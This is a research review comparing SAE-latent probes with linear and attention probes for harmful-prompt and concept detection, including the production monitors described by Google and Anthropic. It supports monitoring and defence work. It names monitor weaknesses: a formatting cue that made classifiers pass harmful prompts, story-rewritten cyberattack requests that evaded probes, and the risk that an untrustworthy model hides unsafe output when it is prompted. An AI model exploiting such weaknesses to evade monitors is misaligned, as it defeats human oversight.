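Kantamneni and colleagues varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and, separately, the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. Adding SAE probes to the collection brought no meaningful average improvement at any setting. The procedure chose SAE probes fairly often, on up to 40 tasks in a given condition. With very few examples, this was partly because many probes had perfect validation scores and the procedure broke ties in favour of SAEs.

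In a third experiment, they gave up to half of the training examples the wrong label. The validation labels were also wrong, so they compared logistic regression directly with a single 128-latent SAE probe, which did worse on average. All three results also held on Llama 3.1 8B.

Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, using Gemma 2 2B. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

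### Single latents and unfamiliar prompts

Kantamneni and colleagues also looked for the best single latent for each task. One for living rooms recognised the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.999, one for Italian subjects scored 0.989, and one for basketball scored 0.943. So on familiar prompts, some latents come close to isolating a concept in the strongest sense. Other high scores are misleading. On three tasks about the topics of news articles, a latent described as responding to mathematical notation scored about 0.99, apparently because the two groups of texts differed in length.

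Kantamneni and colleagues tested the probes on unfamiliar prompts, using shifted versions of eight tasks. Two were deliberately extreme versions of tasks on grammar and logical entailment. Three used prompts in another language, and three had altered names or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Here they compared logistic regression with a single SAE probe, because validation data from the original task are of little use for predicting performance on the shifted one. The SAE probe often generalised worse.

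For example, the living-room latent's AUROC fell from 0.99 on English prompts to 0.64 on French ones. When Kantamneni and colleagues had the phrase translated into 15 languages, the latent was more active on the English phrase than on any translation, and it was not active on the French one at all. It represents the English phrase, or something close to it, rather than the concept of a living room, which its score on English prompts could not have shown.

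This explains more of the failure than irrelevant latents do. On the living-room and entailment tasks, deleting the least relevant latents recovered far less performance than the probes had lost on the shifted prompts. On the third task, recognising politicians, the deletions made performance worse. The paper's main text reports an increase of 0.077 for that task, but the appendix lists it as one where the deletions failed, so the AUROC must have fallen. The relevance ranking was also unreliable. For living rooms, the language model ranked a latent for laboratory equipment as least relevant, yet that latent had the highest AUROC of the eight on the French prompts, at 0.648.

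Linear probes do not always transfer better. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) examines answerability, meaning whether a question can be answered. On familiar data, linear probes were about 90% accurate and the best latents about 80%. On one unfamiliar dataset, a few latents matched the linear probe. On another, about celebrities, the linear probe did badly and a few latents did considerably better. However, someone has to identify these latents before seeing the new data. If they can be identified only by their scores on that data, the result has the same flaw that the quiver-of-arrows procedure is meant to avoid. The paper calls finding such latents an open challenge.

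### Finding flaws in datasets

Latents have also exposed flaws in other datasets, as the question-mark latent did in Google DeepMind's prompts. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that was active on ungrammatical text and had an AUROC of 0.76 on a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Many of its apparent mistakes were labeling errors. For example, the dataset labels "An example of these substances be tobacco" as grammatical. In a sample of 1,000 labels, 25% differed from the majority vote of three language models.

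Another dataset contains texts written by people and texts written by ChatGPT. A latent active mostly on punctuation separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space.

Kantamneni and colleagues first credited both discoveries to the SAE, then found that logistic regression could have led to them too. The sentence about tobacco was among those labeled grammatical that the linear probe most confidently called ungrammatical. When the team ran the human-or-machine probe over more than two million tokens of ordinary text, its highest scores were mostly on punctuation. The SAE was more convenient because a public website already had descriptions of its latents. The SAE might also reveal a flaw that is only the second or third strongest cue in a dataset, whereas a linear probe would blend that cue with the others.

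The SAE clearly outperformed the linear probe on the sentences in the grammar dataset that had wrong labels. The single latent was more accurate there than a probe on 128 latents, which was considerably more accurate than the linear probe. A likely reason is that the latent took its meaning from ordinary text and could not learn the labelling errors, whereas the probes could. People had hoped SAEs would have this kind of advantage, but it did not appear on average in the experiment with randomly flipped labels.

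### Reading every token

*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest positive result for SAE classifiers. The researchers used Gemma Scope SAEs for three Gemma 2 models to train classifiers for safety-related tasks, such as detecting jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic text in several languages. These classifiers often beat both a linear probe and a classifier based on word counts.

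The method differs from a k-sparse probe in two ways. Gallifant and colleagues add up each latent's values over all tokens in the text, then record a 1 if the total exceeds 1 and a 0 otherwise. They also give the classifier every latent, between 16,000 and 131,000 inputs. The linear probe they compare it with reads only the last token's activation. In a long message with one insult near the beginning, the SAE classifier has direct access to the insult, while the linear probe depends on the model carrying that information to the last token.

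Kantamneni and colleagues measured how much such a difference can matter. With probes that read only the last token, SAEs beat the baselines on 2.2% of tasks. When the SAE probe instead received each latent's maximum over all tokens, its share of wins rose to 19.6%. They then gave the baseline access to all tokens as well. Taking the maximum of each coordinate of the activation works poorly, because individual coordinates have no particular meaning and the result mixes numbers from different tokens into a vector that the model never computed. They used a probe that learns which tokens to attend to:

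$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(h_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{h_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{h_s \cdot q}}$$

Here h_t is the activation at token t, v acts as an ordinary linear probe, and q determines how much each token counts. With this probe among the baselines, the SAE's share of wins fell to 8.7%. The comparison used 60 tasks, so this drop amounts to only about six tasks. An earlier Anthropic study reported a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting prompts about biological weapons, but it used the weak coordinate-by-coordinate baseline.

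Much of the advantage that Gallifant and colleagues report may therefore come from reading all the tokens rather than from the SAE. This is uncertain because Kantamneni and colleagues still limited their probe to 128 latents. When they converted the latents to ones and zeros, their results got worse.

Even if the advantage is real, a classifier with 16,000 or more inputs does not show that SAEs isolate the concepts involved. When Gallifant and colleagues restricted the classifier to a few latents, they found much the same gap as in the other studies. On toxic text in several languages, the F1 score was 0.85–0.90 with all latents, 0.80–0.85 for the linear probe, and 0.75–0.80 with a small selection of latents. F1 is high only if a classifier catches most positive examples and raises few false alarms.

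Transfer between languages was less encouraging for the full set of latents. Classifiers trained on English scored 15–20% lower on other languages than classifiers trained on those languages. Averaged over all pairs of languages, small selections of latents did better than the full set, whose results varied widely.

### Concepts taken from the SAE's own list

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) took its 500 concepts from published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each concept came with a latent that supposedly represents it. This addresses the possible objection that a researcher's own list of concepts is bound to miss what an SAE does well. A language model wrote passages expressing each concept. The negative examples included passages that use a related word in a different sense, to catch detectors that respond only to the word.

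They measured detection and steering in two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For steering, a language model gave each altered response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

| Method | Detection (mean AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
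| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Best SAE latent, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE latent whose description supplied the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The difference-of-means method subtracts the average activation on negative examples from the average on positive ones and uses the result as a direction. It needs only 144 labelled examples per concept, and it beat the SAE on both tests.

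The AUROC of 0.695 reflects the descriptions more than the latents. When Wu and colleagues used the same 144 examples to choose a latent, the AUROC rose to 0.917, which closes about 90% of the gap to the best method. So there is usually a single latent that detects the concept fairly well, but the published description often points to a different one. Wu and colleagues attribute the poor result at least partly to the automatically written descriptions, which tend to be about particular words and miss more abstract ideas.

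However, word counts alone scored 0.914. Most of these concepts must have a recognisable vocabulary, despite the passages meant to prevent this, so a latent that responds to a few typical words would do well on them. Google DeepMind designed its harmless rewrites of dangerous prompts to make such a latent fail. A good average on *AxBench* is therefore weak evidence that an SAE will have a latent for something like harmful intent.

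Better detection also did not always mean better steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE. Using labels to choose the SAE latent greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse.

In the later study *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) dispute the steering scores. They labelled latents using posts from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, where users tag each post by topic. They matched each latent to the tag that best fitted the posts on which it was active, then kept the 50 best matches per site, leaving out rare tags and latents with little apparent effect on the output. On several sites, steering with these latents scored about as high as LoRA, a light form of finetuning that averaged 0.615 in *AxBench*. Prompting still scored higher.

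Jørgensen and Hansen make a good case that *AxBench* underestimates what well-labelled latents can do. But they kept the latents that best matched some tag, whereas a person who wants to control harmful behaviour starts with the concept and needs a latent for it. Their result shows that an SAE has some latents with clear meanings and the expected effects, but not how many of the concepts people care about have such a latent.

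### Jailbreaks on four models

The work closest to Google DeepMind's test is SAEGuardBench, a 2026 benchmark. Rahman's *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?* compares probes on latents with probes on the original activations across six datasets and four models.

| Model | AUROC with activations | AUROC with SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.949 | 0.712 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.922 | 0.709 |
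| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.867 | 0.477 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.000 | 0.949 |

The gap is in the same direction as in the other studies, but its size may be unreliable, because this is a preprint by a single author and one of the scores is odd. The 0.477 on Llama 3.1 8B is worse than guessing, so the probe ranked jailbreaks slightly below harmless prompts. Lost information alone cannot explain this, since it only pushes a score towards 0.5. If the shortfall is more than chance, the probe may have learned a cue that pointed the other way in the test data, or the set-up may contain a mistake.

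Rahman blames the SAE's training objective for discarding low-variance directions that separate safe from unsafe prompts. But in Google DeepMind's test, a probe on the SAE's reconstruction still scored about 0.95 on unfamiliar prompts, so lost information alone may not account for scores near 0.7. Another of Rahman's results suggests that fitting the probe was also a problem. When he gave a probe both the latents and the original activations, it achieved between 88% and 106% of the activation probe's performance, depending on the model. In the 88% case, adding the latents made the probe worse even though it still had the original activations.

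### When the right answer is known

In all these experiments, the language model might not use the labelled concept. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) rules this out by generating artificial activations from a known list of concepts, so an ideal SAE would find every concept in the test.

The best SAE design reached an F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes averaged an F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common concepts, with an AUROC of 0.9999. The probes had favourable conditions, with up to 1.6 million labelled activations for training and test data of the same kind. But neither fuzzy labels nor complex concepts can explain the gap here, so at least part of it must come from the latents that SAEs learn.

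## SAE latents and probes in working monitors

SAE probes have beaten probes on the original activations in a few studies of practical monitoring, mostly with classifiers that read every token of a message. But the monitors that Google and Anthropic described in 2026 for their chat models use the original activations.

### Anthropic's classifier for biological misuse

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. They trained the classifiers on synthetic prompts, then tested them on several other synthetic sets and on one they call "human". They used SAEs for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3 Sonnet, and had added biology text to the SAEs' training data. They ask readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments shared at a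 lab meeting.

On the synthetic sets, probes on latents roughly matched or slightly outperformed probes on activations, as long as they used each latent's maximum over the whole prompt. The latent probes lost this advantage on the human set, where the activation probes did slightly better with Sonnet. Bricken and colleagues are not sure why, but they suggest that taking the maximum gives a classifier about 100 times as many active latents per prompt, and so more ways to fit the quirks of synthetic data. If so, the human set is the better guide to how a monitor would perform.

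Latents had their largest advantage over activations on unfamiliar formats. The team translated one synthetic set into other languages, including Korean and Hebrew, and into base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. The AUROC was 0.96 with latents and 0.90 with activations. Rewriting a harmless question about pneumonia in text-message shorthand also changed the activation classifier's output, but not the latent classifier's.

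Anthropic's classifier could use many latents at once, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with the finding that the living-room latent was not active on French. Translation also changes a prompt's wording but not its subject, so an accidental cue in the synthetic prompts, such as a typical way of framing a harmless request, could remain after translation and still help the classifier.

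The team found one such cue in instructions about academic formatting, such as a word count or italics for headers. A latent with a large weight towards "harmless" was active on these instructions. It was active on 10–15% of the prompts in three synthetic sets, and most of those prompts were harmless. The researchers wrote three formatting requests that activated it strongly and attached each to 300 harmful prompts. Both classifiers, including the one that did not use the SAE, rated almost all of the 900 resulting prompts harmless. A similar search using the raw activations led the researchers to phrases of thanks, which rarely made either classifier rate a harmful prompt harmless.

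The SAE exposed a serious flaw in a monitor that did not depend on the SAE. Fixing the flaw was harder. When the team removed the latent and retrained the classifier, scores fell on some of the synthetic sets and stayed the same on the human set. Part of the good performance on synthetic data had come from the cue.

Bricken and colleagues also trained a classifier on the reconstruction error alone, and it did about as well as the others. They suspect this is because the training penalty makes each latent's activation too small in their SAEs, which leaves part of the concept in the error. A classifier can therefore find a concept in the error even when the SAE has a latent for it. This explanation probably does not apply to Google DeepMind's results, because the penalty in a JumpReLU SAE does not shrink activations this way.

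### OpenAI's comparison with prompting

A developer can also ask a language model whether a passage is harmful. Tillman and Mossing compared this method with probes on four tasks: detecting harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. Their SAE had about half a million latents, and the probes used the 1,000 that best separated the two classes.

The researchers also tried prompted probing, which combines prompting and probing. They add a question to the passage, such as whether it contains violence, and train a linear probe on the activation at the last token. The question presumably makes the model gather the relevant information at that token.

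Prompted probing was generally the best method when there were few labelled examples. With many examples, an SAE probe that took each latent's maximum over the passage did about as well. Both then beat a linear probe applied to the last token of the original passage on every task except sentiment. Asking the model directly worked well without any labelled data, but all the probes did better once they had enough examples. The gap was largest for false answers, where the model would have had to recognise its own mistakes.

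In the harassment results, a probe on just ten latents was competitive when it had plenty of training data, which is some of the best evidence that a few latents can be enough. However, SAE probes trained on English passages transferred poorly to other languages, and in two of the four transfer tests they did worse than the plain last-token probe. Anthropic found the opposite. A likely reason for the difference is that OpenAI's non-English passages were not translations of the English ones, so they could also differ in topic and style.

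Tillman and Mossing recommend prompted probing when running the model again on each passage is practical, and SAE probes otherwise. Prompting is also risky if the monitored model is untrustworthy, because the question could signal it to hide unsafe output. A probe that only reads activations the model has already computed gives no such signal. But Tillman and Mossing did not test an attention probe, which also avoids a second run and does not need an SAE. They mention that a much smaller moderation model, finetuned on a different and larger dataset, matched or slightly exceeded their best methods on harassment and violence.

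### Why pooling can decide the result

If a long message mentions a pathogen in its first paragraph and a method of spreading it in its third, a probe on the last token may miss both, because the model computes that token's activation to predict what comes next. Taking each latent's maximum activation across the whole message captures both concepts wherever they appear.

The same operation on raw activations can destroy the signal. For example, if two tokens have activations (3, 0) and (0, 3), a linear probe that subtracts the second number from the first gives them scores of 3 and −3. Taking the maximum of each coordinate before applying the probe gives (3, 3), which has a score of 0. Scoring each token first and then taking the maximum gives 3. Anthropic and OpenAI pooled raw activations before scoring them, although a probe can score each token first without an SAE.

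Pooling across tokens does not always help. On film reviews, Tillman and Mossing's SAE probe did better using only the last token, probably because that token's activations already summarised the sentiment and the other tokens mostly added noise. The same may be true of Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent, where pooling helped little.

Attention probes learn which tokens matter instead of using a fixed pooling rule. When Kantamneni and colleagues added them to the baselines, more than half of the SAE's wins disappeared. But attention probes need enough examples. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that they did consistently worse than simple averaging when one class was rare, and that balancing the classes only partly helped. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cautions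 against attributing all the conflicting results to pooling, because the studies also differ in their latents, classifiers and baselines. It recommends experiments that vary those choices while keeping the model, layer, data and tuning effort the same.

### Personal data at Rakuten

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes an SAE detector in commercial use. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents. Goodfire sells interpretability work and is describing its own product for a customer. The decisive test used Rakuten's private customer messages, so outsiders would find it hard to check.

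The detector runs a separate model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each message and classifies every token without pooling over the message. For privacy, Goodfire trained it only on synthetic messages. In the company's tests on real messages, the SAE probe missed fewer pieces of personal data than the activation probe or the attention probes. It also did better with mislabelled training data. But on English text alone, the activation probe was at least as good.

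Goodfire was surprised that the SAE probe performed best. It suggests several possible reasons, including the size of the shift from synthetic to real data, the Japanese text, and the SAE's relatively small number of latents, which might divide concepts less finely. The choice of classifier may also have contributed. Goodfire's main probes were decision-tree methods, which apply thresholds to one input at a time, and this suits latents better than the arbitrary coordinates of an activation. Goodfire also tried logistic regression and kept the best method for each kind of input, but if it chose using synthetic data, the method it kept for activations may not have been the one that transferred best. The SAE probe also beat the attention probes, which do not rely on thresholds for single inputs.

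As a conventional alternative, Goodfire finetuned DeBERTa, a considerably smaller language model, on the same task. DeBERTa matched the SAE probe at finding the exact boundaries of each piece of personal data and beat it when a partial match was enough. Goodfire argues for probes because a company can add new ones cheaply without retraining a model. It says they cost 10 to 500 times less than prompted language models of similar accuracy, but any probe on Llama would save about as much, with or without an SAE.

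Goodfire's staff have not treated the result as a general rule. SAE latents sometimes do worse than raw activations on tasks including personal data, hallucination and harmful intent, according to the notes to *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a podcast interview with Goodfire's Myra Deng and Mark Bissell. Deng also worked on the Rakuten detector.

### How many alarms are right

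A monitor's usefulness depends heavily on how rare harmful prompts are. Suppose a service receives one million prompts, 100 of them harmful, and its monitor catches 80% of the harmful ones at a 1% false-positive rate. The monitor raises 80 correct alarms, but it also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless prompts. That adds 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct.

Half of the monitor's alarms would be right only if it flagged no more than 80 harmless prompts, a false-positive rate of about 0.008%. A small difference in AUROC between an SAE probe and a linear probe is weak evidence of which would come closer to that rate.

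A second classifier can help by checking only the prompts that the first one flags. If it keeps 90% of the correct alarms and 1% of the false ones, 72 correct and about 100 false alarms remain, so about 42% of alarms are correct. But this assumes that the two classifiers make different mistakes. If both react to the word "bomb", the second will confirm most of the first one's errors.

When the behaviour to be detected is rare, a developer may also have only a few real examples to train on. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained linear, attention and SAE probes on one to ten positive examples. Using all the available negative examples, instead of only as many as there were positives, raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 for spam emails and 0.055 for dishonest answers. But when they tested the spam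 probes on text messages, the share of spam caught at a 1% false positive rate fell slightly.

### The monitors Google and Anthropic describe

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind probes that Google has deployed in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Such requests can be hidden in very long prompts. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so the team trained most of its probes on short prompts and tested them on requests inserted into codebases of up to about a million tokens.

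| Classifier | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Weighted error over all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
| Maximum over tokens | 0.4% | 7.76% | 5.35% |
| Maximum over short windows (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
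| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

Averaging fails because a request of 50 tokens has almost no effect on the average of a million. An attention probe can fail for a similar reason. If one relevant token has an attention score s above that of n other tokens, its share of the total weight is

$$\frac{e^s}{e^s + n}$$

With s = 9.2, the token gets half the weight among 10,000 others but only about 1% among a million. Training on short prompts does not require a probe to learn a larger s.

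Taking the maximum score over all tokens keeps a long prompt from diluting a harmful request, but every additional token is another chance of a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scored above the threshold, independently of the rest, a prompt of 900,000 tokens would have about a 59% chance of being flagged. The selected probe reduces both problems by taking an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and then the maximum over all windows. This makes a single high-scoring token less likely to trigger an alarm, while the rest of the prompt still doesn't dilute a short harmful passage.

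Because attacks are rare, Google's overall error measure counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as much as missed attacks. The selected probe can also pass uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Doing this for 8% of prompts gave a lower error than using either alone, although the error bars are wide. Both still missed many attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. The probe missed 42% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%.

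Anthropic's newer system has a similar structure. An earlier version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used separate language models to check inputs and outputs, which added 23.7% to the cost of running the protected model. The version in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, starts with a linear probe that reads the activations of every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model processes the prompt and writes its answer. If the probe's score is high enough, a finetuned version of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 also examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

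A linear probe adds almost no computation when the model runs. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters would take about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters. A two-stage system also needs stages whose scores are not too closely correlated, and the probe's scores were less correlated with an external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores were with each other.

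Anthropic ran the system for a month in a shadow deployment on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. That is 500 exchanges in a million, so if 100 in a million were harmful, at most a fifth of the flags would be correct. Testers spent about 1,700 hours trying to break the system and found one serious vulnerability, but no jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions.

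Both papers mention SAE classifiers only in their reviews of related work, and neither reports a comparison with one. This omission does not show that SAE probes would have done worse in production, but researchers on both papers knew the alternative well. Four on the Gemini paper had worked on Google DeepMind's SAE experiment, and two on the Anthropic paper had worked on Anthropic's biology classifier.

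Production probes still react to alarming vocabulary. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) found that probes like Anthropic's raised false alarms on legitimate biology because a few technical terms could dominate the score. They averaged the scores of the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows, so that one striking phrase was no longer enough to raise an alarm, and penalised uneven scores on harmless training examples. This raised the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate by 35.55% relative to strong baselines, while AUROC rose only from 0.974 to about 0.982.

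### What a reviewer could check

Someone reviewing 10,000 alarms needs a reason for each one as well as a score. A linear probe can give part of the reason. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a probe that scores every token can produce a heatmap of the text. This shows the reviewer which passage raised the alarm, but not why.

Latents could supply that. If z_{i,t} is the value of latent i at token t, a linear classifier on pooled latents has the score

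$$\text{score} = c + \sum_i w_i \max_t z_{i,t}$$

Each term is one latent's exact contribution, and the token where that latent reaches its maximum shows where the contribution came from. Suppose in a prompt like those Anthropic tested, a latent for dangerous pathogens adds 2, one for aerosols adds 1.5, and one for academic formatting subtracts 4. The total is −0.5, so a classifier with a threshold of zero lets the prompt through. A reviewer who sees the three terms can tell that the formatting should not have mattered.

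Explaining a monitor's verdict by describing its active latents is useful only if the descriptions are right. In *AxBench*, the latent whose published description matched a concept was often a poor detector of it, so a reviewer could receive a clear but false explanation. Reviewers would need to see other texts on which the latent was active, including those where it was only weakly active, and test whether removing it changed the verdict.

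The explanation for an alarm also has to be short, because nobody can check a sum over 1,000 latents every time. Bricken and colleagues illustrate a more readable alternative with a small decision tree that checks whether latents for dangerous pathogens, for making aerosols and for keeping a pathogen viable are active. Their decision trees were less accurate than logistic regression, so a developer might use another classifier to raise alarms and a tree to explain them. But the tree would only show how it reached its own result, and the other classifier might have raised the alarm for a different reason. Goodfire reports that the latents in its detector are very interpretable, but it has not published that analysis.

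A reviewer can judge many harmful prompts by reading the text. An explanation based on the model's internals would be more useful when the text isn't enough, as with a fluent but false answer to an obscure question. The reviewer would then need to know whether the probe had responded to something like the model's uncertainty or only to an unusual name.

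## Whether the model has one direction for harmful intent

Blaming an SAE for having no latent for harmful intent assumes that the model represents harmful intent as a single direction that the SAE could have found. Google DeepMind's linear probe separates harmful from harmless prompts along one direction in Gemma 2's activations. This doesn't confirm the assumption, because other directions might separate the prompts just as well, and the model might use none of them when it decides how to answer.

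### Fitting a harm direction

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, by the independent researcher Isaac Llorente-Saguer, looks for such directions in 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families. The simplest candidate is the mean difference:

$$w = \frac{\mu_H - \mu_N}{\lVert \mu_H - \mu_N \rVert}$$

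Here μ_H is the average activation over 100 harmful prompts and μ_N the average over 100 harmless ones. A prompt's score is w·h, the component of its activation h along w. A second method starts from w and adjusts it to raise a smooth approximation of the AUROC on the same 200 prompts.

The prompts for fitting came from AdvBench and Alpaca. The test added HarmBench and JailbreakBench, which are also sets of harmful requests, and XSTest, which contains harmless questions that sound dangerous. In Llorente-Saguer's copies of the data, every AdvBench prompt ended in a full stop and almost no Alpaca prompt did, so checking the last character would have separated the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer therefore stripped the final punctuation from every prompt.

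The adjusted direction had an average AUROC of 0.982 but caught only 79.7% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. The plain mean difference had an AUROC of 0.975 and caught 70.6%. The two methods therefore differed by 0.007 in AUROC but by nine percentage points in the share of harmful prompts caught. That share matters more for a monitor because harmful prompts are rare in real traffic. All of these prompts were single English messages without jailbreaks. The harm signal persists in models that other people have modified to stop them refusing, where the adjusted direction's AUROC was at most 0.007 lower.

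The direction w is not necessarily the model's direction for harmful intent, because very different directions can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones equally well. Suppose that activations have only two numbers, that two harmful prompts give (2, 2) and (3, 3), and that two harmless ones give (0, 0) and (1, 1). A probe that uses either number alone separates them perfectly, yet the two probes' directions are at right angles. The model might use the first number to decide whether to refuse and ignore the second, but we couldn't tell this from detection scores, which are perfect for both probes.

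### Two directions in one layer

Something similar happens in real models. Llorente-Saguer turned each prompt into one vector in two ways, using the same layer and chat formatting. The first takes the largest value of each coordinate over the prompt's tokens, and the second takes the activation at the very last token. In the four instruction-tuned models, the directions fitted to these two kinds of vector were on average 73 degrees apart.

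Both directions detected harmful prompts well, with average AUROCs of about 0.99 on the type of reading each was derived from. Each also worked on the other's reading, with the maximum-value direction scoring 0.983 on last-token activations and the last-token direction scoring 0.940 on maximum values.

For example, suppose that harmless prompts are close to (0, 0) under both readings, while harmful prompts are close to (6, 1) under the first and (1, 6) under the second. The two mean-difference directions are 71 degrees apart. If we score the second reading along the first direction, a typical harmful prompt gets 12/√37, or about 2, and a typical harmless one gets 0. These scores still separate the groups if they vary by less than about 1 either way within each group.

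Llorente-Saguer also tested what happens when one direction is no longer available. To remove a direction w from an activation x, one subtracts the part of x that lies along it:

$$x' = x - (x \cdot w)\,w$$

In the example, removing the first direction from the second reading moves the harmful prompts from (1, 6) to about (−0.9, 5.7), still far from the harmless ones. Removing it from the first reading moves them from (6, 1) to (0, 0), where they can't be distinguished from the harmless ones. The real models behaved much the same way when Llorente-Saguer removed a direction and fitted a new one to what was left.

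| Direction removed | Reading tested | AUROC before | AUROC after removal and refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the last token | Last token | 0.993 | 0.713 |
| From the last token | Maximum over tokens | 0.978 | 0.984 |
| From the maximum over tokens | Maximum over tokens | 0.987 | 0.598 |

These are averages over the four instruction-tuned models, and the last row uses prompts without chat formatting. The first row is approximate because the paper reports the same test twice, with different results for two of the models. Using the other results, the average is 0.780. With either average, most of the harm signal in each reading lies along one direction, but that direction differs between readings.

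Two random directions in activations of this size (896 to 2,048 numbers) would almost always be within about six degrees of a right angle, so these two, at 73 degrees, are far apart but clearly related. The model never computes the vector of maximum values that the first reading uses, so some of the angle may come from the pooling rather than the model.

The angle may also arise because the two readings pick up two concepts, harm and refusal, rather than giving two views of one. Arditi and colleagues had earlier used the same mean-difference formula at the last token. They called the result the refusal direction because adding it made models refuse harmless requests and removing it stopped them refusing harmful ones. Llorente-Saguer's measurements can't distinguish the two explanations, because models refuse most plainly worded harmful requests, which makes harm and refusal nearly coincide.

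The direction can also change when a developer trains a model further. In Gemma 3, the harm directions of the base model and the chat model were 73 degrees apart. Using the base model's direction on the chat model reduced the share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false-positive rate from 75.1% to 17.5%, although a newly fitted direction worked well. In the other three model families, the direction moved by 17 to 39 degrees and the AUROC hardly changed.

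### Separating harmfulness from refusal

To separate harm from refusal, researchers need prompts that the model gets wrong, either harmful requests that it answers or harmless ones that it refuses. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected both kinds in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, including the harmless request "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?" They used chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

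A chat model receives the user's text inside a template that adds a few special tokens after it. Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the template. At the end of the instruction, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. At the end of the template, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. When the researchers left out the template's closing tokens, Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 96.0% to 58.9%, which suggests that the decision to refuse largely forms at those tokens.

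They then computed a mean-difference direction at each position. On Llama 2, the cosine between the two directions was about 0.1, an angle of roughly 84 degrees. Neither direction involves pooling, so this comparison is cleaner than Llorente-Saguer's.

Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harm direction raised the refusal rate to 94% and the refusal direction raised it to 100%. This result alone does not show that the two directions represent different things, so Zhao and colleagues designed a task in which recognising harm and refusing should lead to opposite answers. After each instruction, they asked the model whether the instruction could cause harm and told it to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.

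For a harmless instruction, the model should reply "No". When the researchers added the harm direction, Qwen2 began replying "Certainly". When they added the refusal direction, it generally kept replying "No". For harmful instructions, subtracting the harm direction changed the reply to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. The other two models gave similar results.

This is good evidence because adding the harm direction makes a model refuse an ordinary request but reply "Certainly" to the question about harm. A direction that only made refusing words more likely could not do both. The refusal direction could be doing little more than that. The result also depends on the forced choice of words. In an online discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader asked what would happen without the forced choice and was told that outputs would be mixed, with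 the model sometimes ignoring the question and declining to answer.

Reading harmfulness at the end of the instruction has its own weakness, because the activation there also depends on which token comes last. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that in 71 of 75 training runs, the identity of this token explained the scores along such a harm direction. Zhao and colleagues took many of their prompts from AdvBench and Alpaca, which Llorente-Saguer could tell apart by whether a prompt ended in a full stop, so Zhao's direction may partly represent how the prompts end. It can't represent only that, since a direction for punctuation would not make a model say that a harmless request could cause harm.

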